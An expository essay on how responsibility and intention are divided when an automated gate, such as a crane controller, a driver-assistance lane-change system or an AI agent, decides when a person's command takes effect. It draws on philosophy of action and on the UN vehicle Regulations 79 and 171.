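# Responsibility when a machine controls the timing of a human's action

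## What it means for a machine to time a human action

In a gated action, a person gives a command and an automated system, the gate, controls whether and when it takes effect. When a driver requests a lane change, some cars wait for a gap in the traffic. Some defibrillators wait for the right point in the heartbeat after a doctor presses the shock button. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that pause all trading after a sharp fall. AI agents also gate actions when they act on a user's instruction at a later time. In all these cases the person chooses the action but not its timing, so when harm depends on the timing, it is unclear how much of that harm the person is responsible for.

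Suppose a crane operator has a pallet of bricks hanging just above head height. She sees that the ground below is empty and presses "lower". The bricks are still swinging, and the crane's controller never lowers a swinging load, so nothing happens yet. Five seconds later a worker walks underneath. Three seconds after that, the swing has died down, the controller starts the winch, and the load comes down and injures him. No part of the crane malfunctioned. If the winch had started at once, the bricks would have been on the ground before he got there.

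### Command, condition, expiry

The operator's press is the initiation, at time t0. From then on the controller keeps testing a release condition, C(t), which at any moment t either holds or does not. Here it holds when the load swings by less than, say, two degrees. The release comes at t1, the first moment from t0 onwards at which C holds. There are two provisos. The wait must not exceed a fixed limit, the expiry T, and nobody may have cancelled the command in the meantime:

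t1 = min { t ≥ t0 : C(t) holds }, provided t1 − t0 ≤ T and nobody has cancelled before t1.

The gate holds the command while it waits. If T runs out during the hold, the command lapses and the person has to give it again. A gate can also refuse a command, which ends it outright. An override is a human act that cancels the gate's decision or forces the command through, for instance with a key that bypasses the swing check.

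In the crane case, t1 comes eight seconds after t0, so T must have been longer than that, say fifteen seconds. If T had been four seconds, the command would have expired before the worker arrived, and the operator would have had to press again, probably after another look at the ground.

Condition C covers only what its designers chose to measure. The operator checked the ground at t0 and the controller checked the swing at t1, but nobody checked the ground at t1. A gate can err by letting through what it should stop (wrongful release) or by stopping what it should let through (wrongful refusal). People can disagree about which releases count as wrongful. Starting the winch was correct under C but wrong given C's purpose, which was presumably safe lowering. A sensor for people under the load would have prevented this accident, but it would also have caused some wrongful refusals, such as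 when a loose tarpaulin blew past.

### Kinds of gate

Gates differ in what they do with a command that fails the test. Some test C only once, at t0, and drop the command if the test fails, so T is in effect zero. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) lists several examples: jet engines whose reverse thrusters engage only when a strain gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground, cars that will not start if the driver's breath contains too much alcohol, and self-cleaning ovens whose doors stay locked above 600 degrees Fahrenheit. Pumps that let patients dose themselves with painkillers typically have a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses and a cap on the total over one to four hours. A patient who keeps pressing will get the next dose almost as soon as the lockout ends, much as if the pump had stored the first press. But that dose follows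 a new press by someone who wants it now, whereas the crane operator's press was eight seconds old.

A waiting gate, such as the crane's, stores the command until it detects a suitable moment. The most familiar example is probably the lift. A passenger presses a button, the button lights up to show that the call has registered, and software selects which car comes and when.

Other gates pause everyone's commands at once. Their condition depends on the state of a whole system, not the merits of any single command. A site-wide stop in high wind would pause every crane, including one with nothing on its hook. In the notation above, command i goes through only when both its own condition C_i(t) and a shared condition G(t) hold. People whose commands wait may have done nothing to cause the pause, and many commands can go through together once G holds again.

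### The people around the gate

The operator is the initiator, and the manufacturer, whose engineers wrote the controller's software, is the designer. Someone else may have set the release condition. For example, the manufacturer might have left the swing limit and the expiry adjustable, and a site engineer might have chosen two degrees and fifteen seconds. The building contractor is the operating organisation, which decided who would work near the crane and what training the operator got. The worker bore the result without having a say in any of these decisions.

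The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) calls the general difficulty the "problem of many hands", meaning that when many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to tell who was responsible for what. Its classic example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person. The entry adds that computing separates acts from their consequences in time, which can obscure the causal connection. The delay is eight seconds in the crane case, and it could be months for an agent with a standing instruction.

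### Radio delay, emergency braking, approval

A delay alone does not make a gate. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm obscures the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks we would not hold the technician responsible, because the technician had too little control, and that nobody else is responsible either, so society absorbs the loss. Distance delays sensible and foolish commands alike, whereas the crane's delay comes from a test that somebody wrote and could have written differently. Excusing everyone therefore seems much less appropriate on the building site than on Mars, where it seems right.

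Emergency braking is different again, because the machine starts the action. When a car brakes by itself in front of an obstacle, or an airbag inflates, there is no t0. The driver may be responsible for having switched the system on, but she did not ask for this particular stop.

In approval, a machine proposes an action, a person agrees, and the machine carries it out. The person makes the last decision, or nearly the last, and can consider the situation as it is when agreeing, whereas in gating the machine makes the last decision. One arrangement can also follow the other. If a user approves an agent's proposed payment on Monday and the agent sends it on Thursday, once the funds have arrived, the approval is a command given at t0 and the wait until Thursday is gating.

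### Where gating falls on the scale of automation

Engineers usually describe the division of work between people and machines by levels. The scale has ten levels and began with *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). At level 1 the computer offers no assistance and the human makes all the decisions. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a set of options, narrows them down, or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human. At levels 8 and 9 it informs the human less often, and at level 10 it ignores the human.

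The crane does not fit any single level. The operator alone decided to lower the bricks, which is level 1. A revised wording of level 1 on PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, allows for the winch because the human does the whole task "except for actual operation by machine". But the controller chose the moment and the operator found out when the load moved, which looks like level 7. Level 6 is the closest in form, but with the roles reversed, because it lets the person stop what the machine has decided, while the crane's controller can stop or hold what the operator has decided.

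The scale treats a decision as one thing, which either the human or the computer makes, but a model by the psychologists Brass and Haggard divides intentional action into what to do, when to do it, and whether to do it at all. *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action* (Zapparoli, Seghezzi and Paulesu, 2017) checked this model against 15 brain-imaging studies and found the components partly separate in the brain. Only five of those studies dealt with timing, and the paper describes the literature as barely sufficient for statistics. The three questions are useful whatever the scans show. The operator decided what to do, while the gate controlled when it was done and, because it could have let the command lapse, partly controlled whether it was done at all.

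Shneiderman also objects that putting human control and automation at opposite ends of a single scale makes people think that more of one must mean less of the other. A design can have plenty of both if they are treated as two separate axes. A crane with a bright "command waiting" light and a cancel button under the operator's thumb would be as automated as one without them, but would give her far more control. Sheridan, too, remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

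Recent scales for AI agents have the same limitation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents by the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these levels to grade risk, and describes the operator as a user who directs all the agent's actions while the agent acts on command. Someone who tells an agent to sell shares once the price passes a limit is an operator while giving the instruction, but by the time of the sale is an observer with an activity log and an off switch. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a person must approve an action, which depends on the design, from whether anyone can undo it, which depends on the action itself. This distinction matters for any waiting command. A cancel button on the crane would have been very useful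 for eight seconds, but not once the bricks had landed.

### Senses of "responsible"

The question of who is responsible for the worker's injury can mean several things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of "responsibility", following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, even if one was not the main cause or is not to blame. The operator's press, the controller's release and the site engineer's choice of a fifteen-second expiry all contributed to the injury.

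Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The operator had to keep people out from under the load, and the site engineer had to choose sensible settings. Porter and colleagues add tests for whether such an assignment is fair: it should be clear, suit the context, be achievable in practice, and not conflict with the person's other duties. A rule that makes the operator responsible for keeping the ground clear until the load lands would fail the achievability test if the crane had no cancel button. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe this situation as a responsibility-authority double bind, in which someone has a duty without enough power to carry it out.

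Moral responsibility makes praise or blame appropriate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts require a causal connection with some control over the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. The operator pressed freely and helped to cause the injury, so her blame depends mostly on whether she knew the crane might wait and whether she could have stopped it.

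According to *What's my role?* (2024), legal responsibility, or liability, can mean having to pay compensation, obey a court order or face punishment. It can also be vicarious, falling on someone who played no part in causing the harm. A court might make the contractor pay the worker even if nobody in its offices helped cause the accident.

Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. It overlaps with moral responsibility, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), citing the Edinburgh Declaration on responsibility for AI, equates with being accountable or answerable. In the crane case, the duty to explain is split between the operator, who can explain why she pressed the button, and the manufacturer and site engineer, who have to explain why the bricks came down when they did.

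Little on this list applies to the controller itself. Porter and colleagues accept that an AI-based system can be a cause and can have tasks, but they deny that it has moral or legal responsibility, because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act differently. The same must hold for a simple swing detector.

### The responsibility gap, and a narrower question

Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody can justly be held responsible for what some machines do. On his account, people are responsible only if they have control, which requires knowing the particular facts around their action and choosing freely among alternatives. The operator is responsible for an ordinary machine that works as the manufacturer specified, because the manual explains what to expect and so gives her control. The manufacturer is responsible if the machine does not work as specified. But the behaviour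 of a machine that learns in use depends on what it has encountered since it left the factory. It makes mistakes as part of learning, and neither manufacturer nor operator can predict what it will do. Holding either responsible for behaviour they cannot control would be unjust, yet society will not give up such machines. Matthias calls the result a "responsibility gap" that traditional concepts of responsibility cannot close.

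Gating raises the narrower question of how far a human act extends. When Matthias's learning version of the Mars vehicle drives into a hole, its own software has picked the route, and one can doubt that any human did it. The crane operator did start the lowering with her press at t0, but she did not choose the release at t1, and the difficulty is whether her act extends that far. This difficulty arises even if the gate learns nothing, as with the crane, whose release condition is a short, simple rule.

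Under Matthias's traditional rule, the operator is responsible for the injury because the crane worked to specification. But the rule rests on the idea that responsibility follows control, and Matthias also says that an operator with reduced control bears less responsibility or none. The operator had full control over whether to give the command, but after that she could at most cancel it. This seems to reduce her responsibility, and it is not obvious who should bear the rest. The site engineer, who chose how old a command may be when the crane acts on it, is a fair candidate.

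It would help to measure the operator's share of responsibility. Douer and Meyer use information theory to compute how much a human contributes to the outcomes of a joint human-machine system, and they find that the contribution is often low even when the human has major functions. But they say their model leaves out time, which is the only difference between this operator and one whose load came down at once.

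A gate can also learn, and then both problems arise together. In one of Matthias's examples, an adaptive lift system leaves an executive, who has presumably pressed the button, waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have foreseen that wait, because the system had changed its own settings in use. By contrast, anyone who read the crane's settings could have foreseen that a load might come down as much as fifteen seconds after the press.

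## Whether an intention still counts when execution comes later

When the crane operator pressed "lower", she intended to lower the bricks. The winch started eight seconds later, and by then she may have been looking at something else. Whether she still lowered them intentionally matters for blame, because people judge someone who does something on purpose differently from someone who merely triggers it.

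### Planning to act and acting now

People often settle what they will do well before they do it. Bratman (1987) treats such future-directed intentions as elements of partial plans, which help people organise their activities over time and with one another. The operator might have decided at breakfast to get the bricks down before noon. That decision would settle what to do but not how, and would not by itself move the bricks. The philosopher John Searle distinguished this kind of intention from the intention in action, which a person has while acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains the distinction by noting that people can act intentionally without planning to, as when someone waves an arm on the spur of the moment.

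In *The phenomenology of action*, Pacherie (2008) distinguishes three levels of intention. A distal intention sets the goal and the outline of a plan. A proximal intention fits the plan to the scene in front of the person and includes the decision to start now. Motor intentions control the movements themselves. Pacherie argues that all three levels continue to guide the action after it begins, whereas earlier theories tended to give the plan no further role at that point. This guidance includes "collateral control", which means noticing side effects and correcting or abandoning the action.

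On a crane without a gate, the three levels would work together. The operator would decide to lower the bricks now, press with her thumb, and watch them go down. If someone walked underneath, she would stop. On the gated crane, her proximal intention reaches only as far as the press, because the controller picks when the lowering begins. Her intention to lower the bricks is therefore more like an intention for the future, even though the lowering began only eight seconds later. Pacherie chose the words "distal" and "proximal" partly so that readers would not think the two kinds of intention differ only in time.

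Ordinarily, someone who plans to act later must still form a proximal intention, an intention to act now, before doing anything, so they have a chance to reconsider. Pacherie writes that a distal intention always involves some faith that one will adapt the plan to the situation when the time comes. The operator has to put this faith in a controller that can adjust only the timing, and only in response to the swing.

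People can set up something similar in their own heads. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studied "implementation intentions", plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that", which specify when, where and how to act. Ample evidence shows that they help people reach their goals, and Gollwitzer's explanation is that they hand control of the behaviour to a cue. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019) point out in *Intentions* that the cue may set off the action even when something the person did not expect and is not attending to makes it a bad idea. This is almost exactly what happened with the bricks.

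Some philosophers, following Elizabeth Anscombe, doubt that intention and action are two things a gate could separate. On their view, someone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it, which is why it sounds natural to say today that a friend "is visiting the zoo next Thursday". The operator would then have been lowering the bricks since the press, and perhaps earlier. The Stanford entry raises a difficulty for this view: if a person who means to walk home by the shortest route has taken a wrong turn, it is hard to see how she is on the way to doing what she intends. Even if the view is right, the gate makes a difference, because during the hold, progress towards the lowering depended on the swing and no longer on anything the operator was doing.

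### The argument that she acted intentionally

There is still a good case for saying that she lowered the bricks intentionally:

1. She meant the bricks to come down.
2. The crane did what its makers had set it to do, under conditions she had accepted.
3. She did not withdraw her intention before the winch started.
4. So she lowered the bricks intentionally.

The conclusion concerns the lowering, not the injury, and someone can do one intentionally without doing the other intentionally. But foreseen harm complicates this. In an example from the Stanford entry, a man whose job is to pump water into a house keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. According to the entry, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intends nor wants to harm them. An operator who saw the worker at second five and did not press the available cancel button would be in much the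 same position, unlike an operator who was looking the other way.

She meant the bricks to come down, but it also matters when she meant them to. If she expected the winch to start at once, she meant to lower them onto ground she had just checked. If she knew the swing rule would delay the winch, she meant to lower them once the load was steady, and only this intention matches what happened.

Whether she accepted the conditions depends on what counts as acceptance. Anyone who uses a machine accepts how it works in a weak sense, but in a stronger sense she accepts a condition only if she knows about it and goes ahead anyway. She may have learned the swing rule in training without hearing of the fifteen-second expiry. The argument seems to hold only if she accepted at least the length of the wait in the stronger sense, because the injury depended on it.

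The premise about withdrawal seems safe in the original case, because nothing suggests that she changed her mind. It is much weaker if she changed her mind and the crane could not detect it.

### Deviant causal chains

An intention can cause exactly what the person intended without the person doing it intentionally. *On deviant causal chains* (2009) quotes the best-known example, which comes from Donald Davidson, who himself explained action by the desires and beliefs that cause it. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens. His desire and belief caused his hold to loosen, but he never chose to let go.

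Davidson answered that the desire and belief must cause the action "in the right way". He thought it hopeless to specify what the right way is, and Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, defends him on this. Mylopoulos and Pacherie are more hopeful. They discuss a suitor who intends to kneel and propose, but is so overcome when he sees his beloved that his knees give way. They suggest that many such cases lack a motor intention between the plan and the movement.

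The operator's press passes this test because her thumb moved as a result of her intention to move it. Her motor intention didn't move the winch, but that is true of every crane, gated or not. The open question is what must be true of the causal chain after her thumb moves.

Suppose her press had short-circuited a wire, the bang had startled a workmate, and he had fallen against a manual lever and lowered the bricks. She meant the bricks to come down, and her press caused that, but only by a fluke. The gate's delay, by contrast, would happen again under the same conditions, and the manual presumably describes it. If causing something in the right way means, roughly, causing it in the way the person had in mind, then the delay doesn't make the causal chain deviant for an operator who knows about the hold.

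The same hold can still be deviant for an operator who does not know about it. If the crane has no "command waiting" light, she might press the button, see nothing happen, conclude that it is broken, and turn away to phone an electrician before the winch starts. Every part has worked as specified, but she had given up on that press, so it would be odd to say that she lowered the bricks on purpose. Whether the crane displays a waiting command can therefore affect whether the lowering was intentional, as well as how safe it was.

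The release condition can also be met for the wrong reason. If the load had stopped swinging because it had snagged on some scaffolding, the controller would have measured a swing of less than two degrees and started the winch, as the crane's makers designed it to. But the operator accepted a steady load as a sign that the bricks were hanging free, so she did not accept a release in these circumstances, even though the condition was met.

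### A change of mind that the crane cannot register

Now suppose that the operator sees the worker at second five and wants to stop, but the crane has no cancel button. The bricks still come down at second eight. She has given up her intention, but her command remains in force. The argument depends on her intention, but the controller can lower the bricks with only her command. In ordinary action this mismatch rarely lasts long, because people who change their minds stop what they are doing.

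A defender of the argument could compare her to someone who posts a letter and regrets it a minute later. The sender no longer wants the letter to arrive, but still sent it intentionally. The comparison seems right about the press, since the operator intentionally gave a command she could not take back, but it does not show that she also lowered the bricks intentionally. Sending a letter is over once the letter is in the box, while lowering the bricks requires them to move, and by the time they moved she was against it. If she knew she could not cancel, she took a risk at t0 and should answer for that. If she did not know, much of the responsibility for the missing cancel button lies with the people who designed the crane or failed to warn her.

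She might also forget about the bricks. Pacherie notes that a person has to keep a distal intention in memory until it is time to act. People who forget an intention usually do nothing, which limits the damage an old plan can do. The crane, by contrast, would carry out the command even if she had forgotten it. Few operators forget a load within eight seconds, but a user could easily forget an instruction that an AI agent has been holding for months.

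### What "when it is safe" commits a person to

A different objection arises when the facts change before the crane acts. If anyone had asked the operator at t0 whether she meant to lower the bricks with somebody underneath, she would have said of course not. So perhaps she never intended what the crane did at second eight.

Ferrero (2009), in *Conditional Intentions*, supports this objection by arguing that most intentions have a "deep structure" of conditions that people do not bother to state. Questions such as "Would you still do it if...?" reveal these conditions. The operator's full intention was something like "lower the bricks if the ground is clear, the cable is sound, nobody is shouting, and so on". After looking at the ground, she took it as given that it was clear and no longer needed to think about it, but that condition remained part of her intention.

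If a condition of an intention can no longer be met by the time of action, then on Ferrero's account the intention is moot, and the person has neither carried it out nor failed at it. A nurse who intends to change a patient's dressing tomorrow if he is still alive does not carry out that intention by killing him. Likewise, lowering the bricks with a worker underneath did not carry out the operator's intention. She intended the bricks to be lowered if the load was steady and the ground was clear, but the crane acted only on the first condition.

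Critics of such hidden conditions reply that a plain intention to lower the bricks never meant lowering them "no matter what", so it needs no unstated conditions. If they are right, the worker's arrival gave the operator an excellent reason to drop her intention but did not cancel it. She never saw him, so she still had the intention when the winch started.

Ferrero's account also leaves room for a reply, because people who act on a false assumption usually still act intentionally. An ordinary crane operator who fails to notice a worker below still lowers the bricks on purpose, though she is wrong that the ground is clear. The gated operator was right that the ground was clear when she looked, but she wrongly assumed it would stay clear until the bricks landed, which could have taken fifteen seconds plus the time of the descent. That assumption would be reasonable on a fenced site but not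 next to a canteen door at noon. So the lowering can count as intentional even though the injury was not, and her fault, if any, lies in relying on a single look for that long.

Ferrero argues that a conditional intention, unlike a conditional command, is in full force from the moment a person forms it, so she must already take any steps needed to be ready and avoid plans that would get in the way. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington analyses conditional commands roughly as follows. If the condition never holds, nobody has commanded anything. The operator must therefore act consistently with her intention while she waits for the swing to die down, even though the command stored in the controller can sit idle until then.

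Ferrero also distinguishes conditions that make an action possible from conditions under which the person would choose to do it. In an example from Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, Donna Elvira vows to tear out the Don's heart if she finds him and he does not return to her. She cannot do it unless she finds him, and she would not choose to if he came back. For the crane operator, clear ground is a condition of the second kind, because she could lower bricks onto a worker but never would. The people who set the swing limit chose it, but for her it is a fact about what the crane can do. The gate has turned somebody else's judgement about safety into a practical limit on her, and she may easily forget what that judgement left out.

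"Lower it when it is safe" normally also means "and not otherwise", so it combines an intention to lower the bricks if it is safe with an intention not to lower them if it is not. A person can rationally hold both only while acting on one does not rule out the other. Ferrero imagines Donna Anna, who intends to go to a party if Don Ottavio goes and to stay at home if he does not. If she has to leave home before she can find out whether he is going, she must give up one of the two intentions and take a chance. An operator who cannot cancel her button press is in the same position. Unless the gate tests the ground or someone else keeps it clear, she gives up her intention not to lower the bricks if it is unsafe when she presses the button. A cancel button lets her keep both intentions, as long as she keeps watching.

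### When a gated action happens

Suppose the operator faints at second three and the bricks still come down at second eight. If she lowered them, when did she do it? Judith Jarvis Thomson's "The Time of a Killing" (1971) started a long debate about a puzzle of the same form.

*Events, Processes, and the Time of a Killing* (2020) gives a version of the case in which a queen pours poison into a king's ear and he dies in hospital three days later. On Davidson's theory, the killing and the pouring are the same event, so she killed him three days before he died. On the view associated with Thomson, the killing lasted from the pouring until the king's death, so if the queen died on the first day, she went on killing him after her own death. The crane case is equally strange, since either the operator lowered the bricks eight seconds before they moved or she was still lowering them while unconscious.

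Bennett (1973), in *Shooting, Killing, and Dying*, argues that an action can acquire a new description after it is over. If one man shoots another in a duel at dawn and the victim dies at dusk, the shooting becomes a killing at dusk. Thomson had mentioned this idea and called it fanciful, but Bennett argues that events often acquire new descriptions in this way. Wagner's mother gave birth to the composer of *Parsifal* in 1813, but nobody could have described the birth that way until he composed it, in about 1880. Prosecutors reason similarly when they charge a gunman with assault and change the charge to homicide after the victim dies, although the gunman has done nothing more. On this account, the operator's press happened while the ground below the bricks was empty. It became a lowering when the bricks moved, and then became part of how she injured a worker.

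The 2020 paper instead treats the killing as a process with stages, like baking a cake. The cook mixes the ingredients and puts the cake in the oven, where it bakes without him. The queen was killing the king before he died, but only the first stage of the killing was her own action. A gated lowering would similarly begin with the operator's press and continue through stages carried out by the controller and the winch.

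Under both solutions, the operator's own action ends at t0. Judging it means asking what she knew and could expect at that moment, and then separately whether she could have cancelled during the hold. When the action occurred also matters in court, because criminal law generally requires the guilty act and the guilty mind to coincide.

The crane case differs from the poisoning because a test that somebody wrote came between the press and the lowering, and the load might have failed it. Only the king's physiology came between the poison and his death. Bennett observes that people are more willing to say "he is killing him" during a shooting if death is certain to follow, and especially if it will follow quickly. At second three, nobody could be certain that the swing would settle before the command expired. If it had not, the press would not have lowered the bricks. So at that moment it was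 accurate to say that she had told the crane to lower the bricks, but premature to say that she was lowering them.

### Authorising a machine in advance

If a person's own action ends with the command, one response is to put much more thought into the command. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes this for military systems that act too fast for anyone to follow, or so slowly that people stop paying attention. Devitt asks whether people could take responsibility beforehand, through an agreement on what the system may do while nobody can intervene. Devitt calls this agreement an "advance control directive", after the advance care directives in which patients record what treatment they want if they become unable to decide.

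Before a mission, a commander would work through possible scenarios with legal advisers, engineers and simulation experts. A simulation would slow down fast operations and speed up slow ones so people could follow each decision at a human pace. The commander would then sign a directive covering the authorised types of mission, the assumed terrain and weather, their goals and appetite for risk, and the records that the system must keep. The directive would also divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the commander. Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and automated defences against cyberattacks.

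Some of these systems do more than control when a command is carried out. An autonomous weapon, for example, can select its own targets. A countermeasure that a commander arms in advance and that fires only when a missile approaches is much more like the crane. Devitt does not endorse any particular weapon, and Australia, the chapter's case study, has not committed to the idea.

The most useful principle Devitt takes from medicine is that a directive's validity depends on how the person came to agree to it. A medical directive carries more legal weight if the patient understood the options and discussed them with experts over time than if there was a single conversation. Similarly, Devitt argues that a commander who received only selected information has not decided autonomously enough to be morally responsible. The principle also helps determine when the crane operator has "accepted" the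 release condition. Her button press expresses real acceptance if she has practised with swinging loads and knows about the fifteen seconds, but hardly does if someone only showed her the buttons that morning.

But medical directives have a poor record, as Devitt acknowledges. They have helped in some settings, such as with dementia patients and with elderly patients in New York during the Covid-19 pandemic, but there is a lot of evidence that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly, and it is very hard to discuss every combination of illness and treatment in advance. Ferrero's account also suggests that people discover many of the conditions on their own intentions only when a relevant case arises, so nobody can list them all beforehand.

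Devitt replies that designers can restrict a machine to functions people can plan for, and that the machine will not abandon the plan or depart from what it is authorised to do. The restriction would help, since far fewer unexpected things happen around a crane on a fenced site than in a hospital ward. But a machine's keeping to its authorisation has drawbacks as well as benefits, since the crane injured the worker by doing so after the facts had changed.

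A medical directive also has a doctor or relative to interpret it at the bedside and consider whether the patient meant it to cover the situation. An advance control directive takes effect when no human can intervene, so people have to write the rules for interpreting it beforehand. If a medical directive does not fit the case, doctors can fall back on ordinary care, but a machine has a fallback only if its designers gave it one, such as stopping and waiting for a new command.

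A patient's directive concerns the patient's own body, while a commander's directive puts other people at risk. Devitt considers the objection that commanders may take the process less seriously because they are not in physical danger, and replies that they risk legal responsibility and moral injury, meaning lasting distress at having been involved in wrongful harm. Those risks may well make commanders careful, but they do not mean that the people the machine might harm have consented, just as the operator's acceptance of the swing rule did not mean that the worker had consented.

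The biggest difference between an advance care directive and a gated action is that doctors use the directive because the patient can no longer decide, whereas the crane operator was still in her seat and able to decide again. A shorter expiry would have made her decide again, much as some cars drop a lane-change request if no gap appears in time. Without such a limit, a command can become what software engineers would recognise as a stale permission. Relying on an old authorisation is easier to defend for a submarine drone that nobody can contact than for a crane whose operator could have pressed the button again.

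## Driver assistance that delays or refuses a driver's command

Some cars change lanes by themselves after the driver signals, and UN rules set how long they must wait first. *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), which covers steering equipment, has allowed these systems on motorways since amendments took effect in October 2018. The UN writes such rules under a 1958 agreement, and the countries that apply them, including the EU states, the UK and Japan, use them to decide which vehicles to approve.

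### From signal to lane change

The driver first has to switch the system on. It works only on roads that physically separate the two directions of traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. When she pushes the indicator, that is the initiation, t0. For one second the car may not move sideways at all. The lane change proper starts when a front tyre touches the lane marking, and this must happen between 3.0 and 5.0 seconds after t0. If we take that touch as the release, t1, then:

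3.0 s ≤ t1 − t0 ≤ 5.0 s

A command to the car expires, as it did with the crane, but the car also has a minimum wait so that other drivers have time to see the indicator. Even on an empty road, unless the driver checks her mirror again during the wait, her last check is at least three seconds old when the car reaches the line.

The car must drop the request if it detects a vehicle approaching too fast in the target lane, loses track of the lane markings, finds that the driver is not holding the wheel, or cannot start the lane change within the five seconds. It must also drop the request if its sideways movement is interrupted, which prevents it from moving up to the line and waiting there. So the car normally refuses when the gap is too short, rather than waiting for a longer one. But the gap test applies when the lane change starts, which arguably lets a car pick a better moment within the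 two-second window. A draft standard from ISO, the international standards body, explicitly allows motorway systems that do all the driving to delay a lane change until conditions are right, or to cancel it.

The driver can cancel with the indicator at any time, switch the system off, or steer against it. Steering against it must take no more than 50 newtons, about the force needed to hold up a five-kilogram bag. The car must show a signal while the request is pending. If it refuses the request, it must warn the driver with a light and also a sound or vibration. Either the signal or the warning would have helped a crane operator who turned away because she thought her crane was broken.

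### Five seconds or seven

The five-second limit was in dispute almost from the start. In January 2019 the carmakers' association OICA and the parts suppliers' association CLEPA proposed a two-step lane change: the driver would signal, then confirm with a second action within seven seconds. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2019), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules, the Dutch expert objected that the one-step version allowed only five seconds.

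Later that year, the electric-vehicle industry group AVERE wanted to extend the one-step limit to seven seconds, after one of its member manufacturers reported problems with the car's dynamics. The UN working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) could not agree. Session records on GlobalAutoRegs show that in 2020 the UK, South Korea, the European Commission and OICA supported the extension, while Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had concerns. The Dutch expert said the manufacturer's design choices had caused its problems, not the regulation.

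AVERE tried again in 2021 with a revised text. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this time Japan and France were also in favour, and South Korea would have preferred an even longer limit. The Netherlands and Norway opposed the change, and Norway's expert questioned its benefit. Sweden, Germany and Finland had reservations. AVERE withdrew the proposal in January 2023.

The Dutch objection seems sound if the diagnosis was right, because a longer limit written to suit one design would have kept every driver's command valid for longer. At 100 km/h, a car travels another 56 metres in two more seconds. But a short limit causes wrongful refusals, and a driver whose request keeps expiring has to keep signalling. None of the recorded objections addresses how long a driver can rely on a glance in the mirror, which is the obvious question about a longer expiry for a gated action.

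GRVA adopted a different change to Regulation 79 at the January 2023 meeting, concerning when the system goes into standby. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working party was still correcting three series of amendments at the same time in January 2026. Since the seven-second proposal is no longer pending, the 2018 limit presumably still applies.

### Commanded, confirmed and announced manoeuvres

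Manufacturers can now also seek approval under the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that control steering and speed together while the driver supervises. One of its aims is to allow functions that Regulation 79 rules out. Its lane-change rules normally keep the three seconds of signalling, but they require only that the car complete a manoeuvre "without undue delay" and set no maximum wait in seconds.

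Regulation 171 distinguishes manoeuvres by how they begin. In a driver-initiated manoeuvre, the driver gives the command unprompted and the car starts the manoeuvre when it is safe, so this is gating. In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the car proposes the manoeuvre and the driver agrees, but the car may still have to wait before starting it. In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the car announces what it is about to do and the driver can stop it, so there is no t0.

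Paragraph 5.3.7.2.3.5 bars the car from starting a manoeuvre, even one the driver has confirmed, unless the target lane is unobstructed and the reason for the manoeuvre still exists, among other conditions. Suppose the car proposes to overtake a slow lorry and the driver confirms, but the lorry takes an exit before a gap opens. When the lane clears, the car must not act on her confirmation, because there is nothing left to overtake.

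A driver-initiated lane change has no equivalent condition, probably because the car cannot detect the driver's reason for it. She might have wanted to overtake the lorry, or to be in the correct lane for a junction that she has since decided not to take. Although the car can check whether the lane change is safe, only the driver can tell whether she still has a reason to make it.

If the car suppresses a lane change, paragraph 6.2.8 requires it to alert the driver with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Otherwise, the driver may plan her speed around a lane change that won't happen.

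The first amended version, the 01 series, became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (Diario Oficial de la Unión Europea, 2025), published in the Spanish edition of the Official Journal, contains two changes to the rule on confirmed manoeuvres. The car now only has to "aim" not to start a manoeuvre unless the conditions are met, and the regulation reserves "aim" for requirements that a system cannot always meet. But the conditions now also require the driver to have looked in a direction that suits the manoeuvre, within an appropriate time before it starts.

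The 01 series also allows the system to initiate manoeuvres on motorways. The driver must have enough time to reject them, and the car may not repeat a rejected manoeuvre unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent. It also may not start such a manoeuvre within seven seconds after prompting the driver to look at the road.

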